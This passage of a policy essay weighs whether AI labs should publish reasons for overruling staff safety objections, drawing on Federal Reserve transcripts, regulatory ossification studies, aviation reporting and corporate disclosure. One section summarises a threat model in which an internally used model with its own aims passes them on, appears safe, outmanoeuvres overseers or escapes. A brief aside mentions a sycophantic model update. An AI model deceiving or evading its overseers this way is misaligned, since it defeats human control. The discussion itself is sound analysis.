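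In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to get around this problem. They reasoned that publicity should matter most to newer members, who still had reputations to make, so they compared how newer and more experienced members changed. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993 over the four years before and after that date. They used software to sort the members' words into topics, and counted statements, questions and numbers.

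At each meeting, members first gave their views of the economy, which they had prepared over several weeks, and then discussed what to do, usually after Greenspan had stated his preference. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were reading out longer speeches and arguing less. Some of the drop in statements may not be real, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed short interjections.

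The newer members started citing more numbers and covering more topics in the discussion of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. But they took less part in the policy discussion. Compared with those of colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, their statements fell by an extra 34% of the earlier average and their questions by an extra 52%. They also became less likely to use the language of dissent, though by only a few percent. Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in dissent for the committee as a whole. When they ran their comparison on Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the result pointed towards more conformity among newer members but was not significant.

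The two studies therefore found effects in the same direction, but the evidence that members argued less freely is stronger than the evidence that they stopped dissenting. A lab might see a similar change, with testers bringing better data to a release meeting but asking fewer awkward questions once the chief executive had spoken.

### Did the Fed decide better or worse?

Hansen and colleagues think the extra preparation mattered more than the conformity. After 1993, the topics that newer members raised better predicted what their colleagues, including Greenspan, would talk about later. The researchers take this as a sign that newer members had more useful things to say, but it could also mean that these members had become better at guessing what Greenspan wanted to discuss. The researchers accept that their result does not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

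Iaryczower and colleagues built a mathematical model of how members vote when they care about both policy and their reputations, and used it to estimate how often each member recommended the right policy. They estimated that publicity made correct recommendations more likely in recessions and overall, but less likely in booms. The overall improvement came mainly from members who habitually preferred high or low rates and suppressed that preference to look competent and unbiased. Members may therefore disagree less because they are setting aside their biases as well as because they are afraid to object. Nobody can observe which recommendations were correct, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that the economy is always in one of two states.

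The same study found that regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts after 1993, perhaps because people there would one day read what they had said. Some safety staff may also write with outsiders in mind, such as future employers or other safety researchers, who might admire a dramatic warning more than a careful one.

Publication may also have moved the real argument out of the formal meeting. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) describe a committee of experts who want to look competent. Competent people should reach the same answer, so open disagreement makes them all look worse. If they must publish a transcript, they settle their differences informally beforehand and show no disagreement in the meeting. The decision can suffer if some members miss the earlier conversation, because the rest decide without knowing what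 those members know.

Greenspan did hold such conversations. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman visited each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that these visits explain their findings, because the findings became stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan. The visits are more consistent with the larger study, in which disagreement fell more than twice as much among governors as among regional presidents, whom Greenspan did not visit. At a lab, where executives and safety staff often share a building and a messaging system, moving the argument into private conversations would be even easier.

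### Why publishing advice can make it worse

Hansen's co-author Andrea Prat had already worked out how an audience can worsen an expert's judgement. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), he distinguishes between the audience seeing what the expert did and seeing how it turned out. His simplest example is easy to adapt to a tester who must call an AI model dangerous or safe.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Half of all testers are good and half are bad, but testers do not know which kind they are. A bad tester's evidence is no better than a coin toss. A good tester always spots a dangerous model but does no better than a coin toss on a safe one. Testers care only about looking like good testers.

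If the audience learns only whether the tester was right, the tester's best strategy is to follow the evidence, because that gives the best chance of being right. The tester is then right three-quarters of the time when the model is dangerous and half the time when it is safe, or five-eighths of the time overall.

Now suppose the audience also sees the recommendation. If it expects testers to follow their evidence, it will judge them as follows.

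| Tester's recommendation | Chance of being a good tester if the model proves dangerous | Chance if the model proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Safe" | 0 | 1/2 |

Calling the model dangerous never makes a tester look worse than calling it safe, and sometimes makes the tester look much better. So a tester will call it dangerous even when the evidence suggests it is safe. Once every tester does this, the recommendation carries no information and is right only half the time. The audience also can't learn which testers are good at the job.

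In this version, publicity produces too many warnings. It would produce too few if good testers were instead the ones who could always recognise a safe model. Prat's experts give whichever answer the audience associates with ability, so the effect at a lab would depend on whether readers admire people who find problems or people who stay calm.

The damage also depends on how lopsided the testers' skill is. If good testers raised a false alarm on a safe model no more than a quarter of the time, instead of half, honest advice would survive publication. Prat also shows that revealing recommendations is safer when the audience is more likely to see the results, because a tester who ignores the evidence is then more likely to be caught. He concludes that an organisation should not reveal advice before its consequences are visible. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases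 working papers and internal recommendations only once the government has carried out the decision.

This is a problem for AI labs because outsiders may learn within weeks whether users can get past a safeguard, but may never learn whether a model came close to causing a catastrophe. Results therefore give testers the least incentive to be honest about the largest dangers. Real testers also care about more than their reputations, and many have a fair idea of how good they are. Prat says this would weaken the pull towards conformity without removing it.

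### Lawsuits and the paper trail

A published decision to overrule an objection would also help anyone suing the company. People who claim a company was negligent want to show that it knew about the danger, and an overruled objection is good evidence that it did. US courts can already make a company hand over internal memos during a lawsuit, but publication would alert lawyers before they sued and show them which documents to request.

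Companies have responded to this kind of risk by discouraging staff from writing things down. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company's own investigation, led by the lawyer Anton Valukas, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. A 2008 training presentation told staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports and to write "does not perform to design" instead.

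Google, which owns a leading AI lab, has done something similar over competition law. In his 2024 ruling that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, Judge Amit Mehta criticised it for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail. For example, it deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default and encouraged employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails so that it could claim the messages were confidential legal advice. He did not penalise the company for this.

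Jurors may not give a lab credit for publishing a careful answer to a safety warning, even though the answer shows that the lab took the warning seriously. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi asked nearly 500 people to act as jurors in a case against a carmaker that had decided not to fix a hazard. They were no more lenient when the company had first weighed the cost of the repair against the lives it would save. An honest explanation that a safeguard cost too much could therefore expose a lab to larger damages than a vague one.

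American judges have often been less worried about candour. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and a federal appeals court refused to recognise a special privilege for them. It reasoned that companies would keep holding such reviews anyway, if only to avoid accidents and lawsuits. GM did keep holding meetings, but its employees stopped taking notes. Nobody knows how common this is, because researchers can't count objections that were never written down.

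### What aviation and medicine do

Airlines and hospitals also need employees to write down things that could later be used against them, so lawmakers have limited how others can use the reports. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misreading the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

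The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA will not use the reports to punish people, and it waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The number of reports has grown from about 400 a month to several thousand, although some of that growth comes from heavier air traffic, easier electronic filing and reports that airlines pass on from their own schemes.

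A 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported and made it an offence to disclose their identities. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, the country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together roughly tripled, which suggests that controllers had been hiding many of these incidents. But the same law made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to the protections alone.

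The evidence from medicine is weaker. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports to approved safety organisations and generally keeps those reports out of malpractice suits, though patients can still obtain their medical records. The health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation by 2019, but that figure does not show whether staff reported more errors. An earlier study by the same office found that hospitals' internal systems had captured only about 14% of the harm done to a sample of Medicare patients in 2008, when the federal scheme was just starting. Staff had usually failed to report the rest because they did not think it needed reporting, a problem that legal protection would do little to fix.

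Pilots and controllers who file safety reports are often reporting their own mistakes, so a promise not to punish them removes their main fear. A tester who objects to a release has usually done nothing wrong. The risk falls on the executives who overrule the objection, and a law that protected only the tester would leave those executives with the same reasons to keep the objection out of writing.

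The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about why an aircraft crashed, but federal law bars people from using those conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. They can still use the facts that investigators collected. A similar rule could keep a lab's published reply out of court while leaving its test results and the original warning available to people the model had harmed. The lab would have one less reason to write a vague reply, although the warning could still be used against the company.

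### Ways to limit the harm

The easiest way to protect objectors is to leave out their names. NASA's scheme and the FDA's practice of naming only reviewers who agree to it suggest that organisations can publish useful detail this way. It works less well in a small team, where colleagues can easily guess who wrote about a particular test, and it does not hide the author from the boss. Anonymity may also give objectors less reason to prepare carefully, if the Fed's newer members prepared harder because readers would know who had said what.

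Delaying publication gives objectors less protection than one might expect. The Fed waits five years to publish its meeting transcripts, and its members still changed how they spoke. A lab would also replace its model several times in five years, so the information would no longer be useful. Prat's argument supports a shorter delay, until outsiders can see some results, and it applies more to the staff's advice than to the company's reasons. A lab could publish its reasons when it releases the model and the original objection some months later.

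Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee spend one day debating freely and a second day reading prepared statements of their views. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, reviewed the Bank's practices and advised it to publish transcripts of the second day only. The London School of Economics says that research by its own professor Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey helped him resist calls to publish everything. The Bank adopted the policy in 2015 and releases the transcripts after eight years. Hansen and colleagues approve, arguing that publication encourages care in prepared statements but harms free debate. They base this on what happened at the Fed, though, not on a study of whether the Bank's debates stayed open.

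At a lab, this would mean publishing a short final statement of the objection, approved by its author, and the company's answer. Emails, drafts and meeting notes would stay private. Of the available protections, this one fits the Fed evidence best, because members there contributed more to the part of the meeting they could prepare for and less to the part where they had to react. It would not stop a manager from pressuring the author before the statement was final.

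Protection from retaliation, which whistleblower laws partly provide, deals with that pressure more directly. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, said that a young regional president with a family to feed tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. But job security does not seem to be enough. Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years, yet in Iaryczower and colleagues' data their disagreement fell by more than that of the regional presidents, who need reappointment every five years. An employee the company cannot fire may still want a promotion, an interesting project or the good opinion of colleagues. Even the nuclear regulator's staff have often doubted that their formal right to dissent makes much difference.

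## Would review of reasons slow decisions down?

The main worry about court review is that agencies will slow or abandon decisions because the procedure has become too burdensome. American lawyers call this ossification, a word that E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, took from medicine, where it means turning to bone. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) makes the classic case. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to write an explanation that will survive hostile judges, and McGarity thought this might take longer than any other part of making a rule. Some agencies therefore never start, while others take years, give up after publishing a proposal, or turn to informal methods that avoid the procedure.

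A lab might react similarly to a duty to publish reasons. It could release a model late, shelve it, or use it in a way the duty does not cover.

### The car-safety agency

The usual example is NHTSA, the agency in the airbag case. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) retells the history from their 1990 book, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*. Congress created the agency in 1966 to write standards that would force carmakers to develop safer technology, and added a power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought. Carmakers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. Judges then asked for real-world evidence that the technology worked, which the agency could not provide because hardly any cars used it yet. Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules, including cases on passive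 restraints and antilock brakes.

Courts were much more lenient about recalls. NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles, even if no one had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, and by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped making major new rules. The shift from rules to recalls probably did little for safety, since a 2008 federal study attributed only 2.4% of crashes to vehicle failure.

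As with an untried safety device, nobody can know how an AI model will behave with millions of users until the company releases it. A court that demanded evidence of that behavior beforehand could block almost any release.

Mashaw and Harfst blame Congress and presidents as well as judges. In 1974, after furious complaints from drivers, Congress banned devices that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Later presidents appointed agency heads with little interest in new rules. The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data don't support the supposed slump in rules and surge in recalls. Six court defeats are also a small sample for a general theory of how government works.

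NHTSA returned to making rules around 2000, but mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting or planning to fit, so the industry had little reason to sue. An organisation can therefore get through court review by attempting less. That would worry people who want AI companies to move quickly, though others might welcome it.

### Counting the rules

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for the same pattern across the whole US Department of the Interior. They collected 2,718 rules that the department issued between 1950 and 1990, on subjects from endangered species to mining, and matched each to its proposal. They divided the period into the years through 1975, roughly when scholars say ossification set in, and the years after.

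| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, partly because Congress had made it responsible for protecting endangered species. Only 17 rules in the collection took five years or more. The Yackees looked for a shift towards press releases, internal orders and other informal substitutes for rules, and found no sign of one.

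Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. Most rules are uncontroversial and go through easily. In his view, the problem is with the hundred or so each year that have large economic effects. The Yackees also measured only from the date an agency published its proposal, by which time it may have done most of the work. Pierce cited Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, who studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven in all.

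Pierce is right about the missing years, but he calls the slowdown in the Yackees' data relatively small, even though the share of rules finished within 200 days had halved. Their figures support a weaker version of his argument, because they show that ordinary rules took months longer but not how much longer the largest ones took.

Broader studies have not settled the question. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell 2008) used a government database of planned rules and found that agencies were still producing many of them. But its data begin in the 1980s, so they cannot show what agencies did before the courts became stricter. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) covered all federal agencies that were making rules from 1983 to 2006. It found that extra procedures did not unduly delay most rules and may even have sped some up, though the benefit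 faded as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee 2025) surveyed 1,460 heads of state agencies and also found that agencies were issuing many rules.

These counts cannot include rules that nobody began. An official who expects to lose in court may drop an idea before writing anything down, and Yackee and Yackee accept that they cannot test for this. They can only point out that agencies giving up on rules would be unlikely to issue more of them.

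A decision to release a powerful model over the objections of safety staff is more like one of Pierce's hundred important rules than one of the thousands of routine ones, so the reassuring averages are weaker evidence about labs than they first seem. But a lab makes few such decisions and can assign far more people to each one than the Park Service could.

### Did review make the rules better?

Delay may be worth accepting if the decisions improve. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed up agency decisions that appeals courts had sent back and found that the challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of them. In most of the rest, the agency ended up close to its original decision.

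William Jordan reached a compatible result in 2000 when he studied whether agencies kept their policies after the federal appeals court in Washington sent back their rules between 1985 and 1995. According to Yackee and Yackee's summary, agencies saved at least part of the original policy in 56 of 61 cases, often just by explaining it better. Losing in court therefore did less damage than officials feared and changed agencies' minds less often than reformers might hope. Neither study measured whether the revised decisions were better than the originals.

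The results of court review vary with the kind of decision. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Disability Programs* that most claimants received benefits after courts sent their disability claims back. The US veterans' appeals court also sends back many claims, but this has lengthened the queue without raising the share of claims that the agency grants. That court often returns a case without deciding who is right. A reviewer who only tells a lab to explain itself better might similarly take up the lab's time without affecting the release.

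Most rules never reach a judge. Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the 90 EPA air-pollution rules studied, or about seven. Judicial review could have improved the other 83 only through EPA's expectation that someone might sue. That expectation may have helped industry more than the public, because companies could better afford a lawsuit. Wagner and colleagues found that industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with EPA over these rules as public-interest groups did. A lab would likewise focus most on whoever could take it to court, which might be its shareholders or competitors instead of the people at risk.

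The clearest gain is that the public can read fuller explanations. In 1959 the Park Service responded to comments on a rule about two parks in Utah by stating only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", so readers could not tell whether anyone had presented any. In 1986 it restricted protest signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, and answered the comments in nearly 6,000 words, which gave opponents of the rule reasons they could dispute.

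### Environmental impact statements

Critics of mandatory explanations most often cite the environmental-review law at issue in the *Seven County* railway case. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the law, reported that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken an average of four and a half years, with a median of three and a half. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, although under the council's rules agencies had been expected since 1978 to keep the main text under 150 pages in ordinary cases.

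These figures describe the largest projects. Agencies write a full statement for fewer than 1% of the actions the law covers. The figures also include time when a developer is changing the design, looking for money or waiting for a state permit, so writing the statement accounts for only part of the delay.

Agencies add pages to protect themselves in court, although they usually win. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined appeals decided between 2013 and 2022 and found that agencies won about 80% of them. But the average case ended 4.2 years after the agency approved the project or finished its study. An opponent with a weak case can therefore delay a project for years if investors will not build until the lawsuit is over.

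In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for the most complex. The old page limit had failed because agencies could be sued for leaving something out but risked nothing by writing too much. Agencies also have no obvious place to stop, since a project can have endless indirect effects. A lab answering a particular objection would have a much narrower task, though the task could still grow if staff filed dozens of objections or if a court could fault the company for points that no objector had raised.

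### Writing, waiting and the fear of reversal

Writing down reasons takes little time if the person deciding already has them. Priti Patel answered her permanent secretary's objection to the Rwanda scheme on the day she received it. A 4,000-word explanation, the average for later Park Service rules, takes someone who knows the subject a few days to write. If the evidence is missing, it takes longer because the decision-maker has to find out something they arguably should have known already.

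Pierce, who thinks ossification is a serious problem, gives an example of an agency that had to state reasons and still acted quickly. In 1852, after a series of steamboat explosions, Congress created a board of inspectors to make rules about boilers and license the people who ran them. The board had to state reasons for each action, but no court could review them. Within five years it had done what was needed to cut explosions by 80%. NHTSA, which is subject to court review, took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. Boilers were a simpler problem than modern cars, and the board's reasons may have been thin because no judge would read them. But the comparison suggests that court review causes most of the delay, and that a legislature can require reasons without court review.

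Review delays a decision only if the decision cannot take effect until the review ends. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, describe EPA's limits on toxic emissions from power plants. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2015 that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Most of the power companies that had sued then asked for the rule to stay in force, because they had already invested in equipment to comply with it. EPA supplied the missing reasoning the following April, and the limits applied throughout. For a lab, the same arrangement would avoid delay but leave a possibly dangerous model in use during the review.

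Fear of reversal is harder to measure, because it affects decisions that never reach a reviewer. It can discourage frankness. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, found that courts were less likely to strike down a rule if the agency had done a good economic analysis, but only if it explained how it had used the analysis. The explanation also appeared to invite closer scrutiny, so an agency with a poor analysis was safer not discussing it. A lab's lawyers might likewise advise it not to discuss weak test results. Labs would fear reversal less if the worst outcome were an order to write a better answer, and much more if a court could withdraw the model or award damages.

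### One lab's calendar

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The table shows when customers would have received each model if the company's leaders had overruled a safety objection before each release, an assumption made only for the sake of the arithmetic.

| Model | Statement on the day of release | 30-day wait | Court review lasting a year |
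|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 7 March 2026 | 5 February 2027 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 16 May 2026 | 16 April 2027 |

A same-day statement does not delay a launch if someone writes it while engineers prepare the release. With the 30-day wait, customers would get every model a month later, but the two Opus releases would still be 70 days apart because the company can work on the next model during the wait. The company would also lose a month's advantage over any competitor that did not have to wait, which matters a good deal when rivals are only weeks apart.

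These are also worst cases, because a release that nobody objected to would not have to wait. If leaders overruled an objection to one release in ten, a 30-day wait would add an average of three days per release.

The month's wait would be meant to let an outsider read the reasons while someone could still stop the release. It would do little for the leaders' thinking, since they would already have decided. It would do harm if it delayed an urgent repair. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within four days, and requiring the company to wait a month before restoring the older version would have protected nobody.

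Ordinary court review is too slow to decide whether a particular model should be released. At one Opus model every 70 days, Anthropic could finish five more during a year-long case, and customers would then receive a model that the company had long since stopped using. Even a year is optimistic, given how long lawsuits over environmental reviews take. If the model stayed on sale during the case, the company would lose no time, but the judgment would come too late to matter much. Courts could still punish a company that had published no reasons or false ones.

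### A duty that applies only to going ahead

An executive who overruled a safety objection would have to publish an explanation and take the blame if things went badly, while one who gave in to the same objection wouldn't have to explain anything to the public, even if the objection was weak. Leaders might then hold back useful models because answering an objection would be embarrassing. Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulators, who get blamed for approving a harmful medicine but rarely for keeping a good one from patients, because nobody can name the people it would have saved.

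Supporters can reply that labs, unlike drug regulators, are under pressure to move quickly. A regulator earns nothing from an approval, while a lab earns revenue from a release and may lose customers if it delays. The executives who answered a warning about monitoring by citing the schedule were not being too cautious. A delayed release can also still go ahead later, but a lab may be unable to undo a serious accident. On this view, a small push towards delay corrects an existing bias towards release.

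This reply depends on the model and on what competitors do. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers, but delaying it also keeps it from the people who fix those flaws. If a less careful company releases a similar model in the meantime, the public may face much the same risk without the better safeguards. This is roughly Anthropic's argument against pausing when other labs don't. No one has shown that labs in general release models too early, although warnings from their own staff suggest that they do.

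The push toward delay would also be limited, because leaders can avoid having to explain themselves by doing what the objection asks, which need not cause delay. The employees who wanted better monitoring at OpenAI, for example, were asking for computing power and engineers' time. An objection that asks only for "more testing" is more likely to cause open-ended delay, because the company can never be sure it has done enough. Staff could reduce that problem by stating which test they want and which result would satisfy them.

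Another answer is to make the duty symmetrical, so that leaders must also explain holding back a model that their safety staff consider ready. Agencies have a similar duty, since the airbag case was about dropping a rule. But courts are much less effective when an agency does nothing. Glicksman and Hammond recount how EPA spent years putting off its answer to a petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos, until a court ordered a decision by March 2017. For labs, the case for symmetry is fairly weak. Sales staff and investors already press for releases that safety staff support, and publishing an explanation for every postponed product would reveal the company's plans to competitors.

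### Models the public never sees

A rule that delays only public release may also leave the most dangerous use of a model unrestricted. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, makes this argument about AI safety measures in general. It is less concerned with customers' use of a new model than with the company's own, because the company can use the model to help build a stronger one, and that one to build the next. If an early model in the chain has aims of its own, it may pass them on to its successors. By the time a model capable of taking over is ready for release, delaying the launch would be too late, because the model could appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, or escape.

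Delay could make matters worse. If the public sees only models that are months out of date, governments and outside researchers will underestimate what the company has, and only a few people inside it will be able to use the most powerful systems. Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. That voluntary delay was about four times as long as the 30-day wait in the table, and the company's staff could use the model throughout.

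The author is tentative and gives several reasons for doubt. Public release lets criminals as well as researchers use the model, and a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release also gives other companies a tool for speeding up their own AI research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. A company that gets used to delaying releases may also become more willing to delay internal use. A short wait after an overruled objection would widen the gap much less than the four months Anthropic chose for itself.

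The more direct reply is to apply the duty to internal use too. Before relying on a model for its own research, a company would then have to answer employees who objected, even if it never planned to sell the model. This would remove the incentive to keep a disputed model in-house, much as NHTSA might have kept making rules if judges had examined its recalls as strictly as its rules.

Internal use is harder to regulate with a fixed waiting period, though, because it may not begin on a single date as a launch does. Staff may start using an unfinished model one team at a time, and safety researchers have to run it to find out what is wrong with it. A 30-day wait before any internal use would delay their tests too. A better rule would let the tests go ahead but require the written answer before the company gives the model wide access to its systems or lets it do research with little supervision.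 The company might have to send that answer to an outside reviewer in confidence, since publishing it could reveal a model that competitors did not know existed.

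## Would the published reasons be boilerplate?

An AI lab that had to publish its reasons for overruling a safety objection could write that it takes safety seriously, considered every view and concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is boilerplate, wording that would fit any decision and so explains nothing about this one. It is also the easiest way to comply, since a company can reuse it for every release and nobody can prove it false. A specific explanation takes staff time, may help competitors and can turn out to be wrong, in which case it becomes evidence in a lawsuit. Viscusi's mock jurors gave a carmaker no credit for having weighed the cost of a repair, which would give a company's lawyers another reason to keep the wording vague.

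Company boards, online platforms and firms listed on the US stock market have had to explain themselves in public for years. Their explanations show how often companies write boilerplate and when they write something more specific.

### Boards that depart from the code

Companies listed in Britain follow a code of good practice for boards, which covers matters such as how many directors should be independent of management. Under a rule known as "comply or explain", a company may depart from any of the detailed provisions if it explains why in its annual report. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. More companies complied each year, but those that didn't often gave standard explanations.

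In the working-paper version, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005) sorted the explanations by whether they mentioned any specific circumstance that a reader could verify. Roughly two in ten departures came with no explanation, six with a general one and two with a specific one. This was a generous test, because they did not assess whether the specific reasons made business sense.

One provision called for a senior independent director whom others could go to with concerns. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present". Another company, BBA, wrote in 1998 that three new non-executive directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle before choosing one of them. A shareholder could check BBA's claim and ask again a year later, but the explanation from Reuters contained nothing to check or follow up.

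Most companies kept the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. Arcot and colleagues blame this partly on shareholders, who were supposed to enforce the code but seemed to care only about whether a company complied. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions in the study and had no non-executive directors. In its 2004 report, Morrison said its directors were "mindful of the provisions" and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently raised no objection until that July, when the company issued its first profit warning. They then pressed for new directors rather than better explanations.

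Shareholders may have earned less because they took little interest in the explanations. Adjusted for size and valuation, companies that complied or gave specific explanations returned over 12% a year more to investors than companies that gave general explanations or none. The comparison doesn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true gap may be smaller. But it suggests that an empty explanation was often a sign of a badly run company, and that few investors noticed.

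The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the code, reviews a sample of annual reports every year. The number of companies disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). Part of the fall came from departures from a provision on executive pensions, which were once common but numbered only three by 2025. But companies had also learned that investors and their advisers distrust any departure. The FRC (2026) said in March that this distrust leads companies to declare full compliance even where another arrangement would suit them better, resulting in boilerplate.

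Some of those declarations were untrue. The FRC's guidance *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), published the same month, reports that several companies claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from the code. It also gives examples of weak explanations for keeping a chair who was not independent. One company wrote only that the non-executive directors had decided the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". The FRC wants companies to give the background to a departure, the reason for it, the risks and what they are doing about them, and the date it will end.

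The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026) reported that 39 of 100 companies had disclosed a departure from the code, the first rise in years. Some explained the risks and their precautions clearly, but the quality of explanations was still inconsistent after more than three decades of comply or explain under the code and its predecessors. Reports also too often described what the board had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

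An AI lab could expect similar suspicion. If every published decision to overrule an objection led to bad headlines, leaders would have a reason to claim that they had accepted the objection "in substance" and so had nothing to explain.

### Platforms that remove posts

When the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to tell a user why it removed or restricted a post, the platform must also send a copy of the explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. The law requires these statements to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. The database held more than 4.7 billion of them by November 2026.

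Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, soon after the database opened. The form has one compulsory free-text field, of up to 5,000 characters, for the facts behind the decision. Google Shopping, which sent more than half of all the statements, filled it 99.5% of the time with the same paragraph, which lists the kinds of information Google considers when it reviews content. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote the same single sentence, stating that it had investigated on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used one sentence for posts and another for accounts, and in both they stated only that the item broke the terms of use.

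The shopping site AliExpress was the exception. It told one seller, for example, that a product looked too much like a particular logo and could confuse buyers. The seller could change the product or dispute the comparison.

Much of this text is generic because nobody wrote it for the case. *Trading nuance for scale?* covers 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that software carried out the vast majority of the decisions. The share varies widely between companies. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, studied 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 and found that TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled almost none that way, although it often acted within moments of a post appearing.

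The design of the form may also be at fault. Platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 categories, including one for "other" violations of their terms. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the official subcategories of "other" include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Anything a platform bans violates its terms, so "other" is always a correct choice. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, likewise concluded that the database's design prevents it from meeting its goals, whatever the platforms write.

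*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, November 2026), a small study, suggests that the explanations still lack detail. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade them and then checked the grades. Eighteen of the 25 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", and the database accepted it. The best statement named two permissions that a browser extension requested but did not use.

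A lab would have less excuse for boilerplate than these platforms. TikTok makes far too many decisions for people to explain each one, while a lab might overrule a formal safety objection a few times a year. But the database is a warning against turning the duty into a tick-box form. It also leaves out the removed posts, to protect users' privacy, so outsiders can't judge whether a reason fits the case. They would have the same problem if a lab published its reply without the objection.

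### Annual reports that hardly change

American public companies must describe their business and its risks in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 2014 these reports were more than six times longer than in 1995, according to the NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in 2017 that the reports had also become more repetitive and less specific since the mid-1990s, and that new disclosure requirements explained most of the extra length. This suggests that requiring companies to disclose more led them to write more boilerplate.

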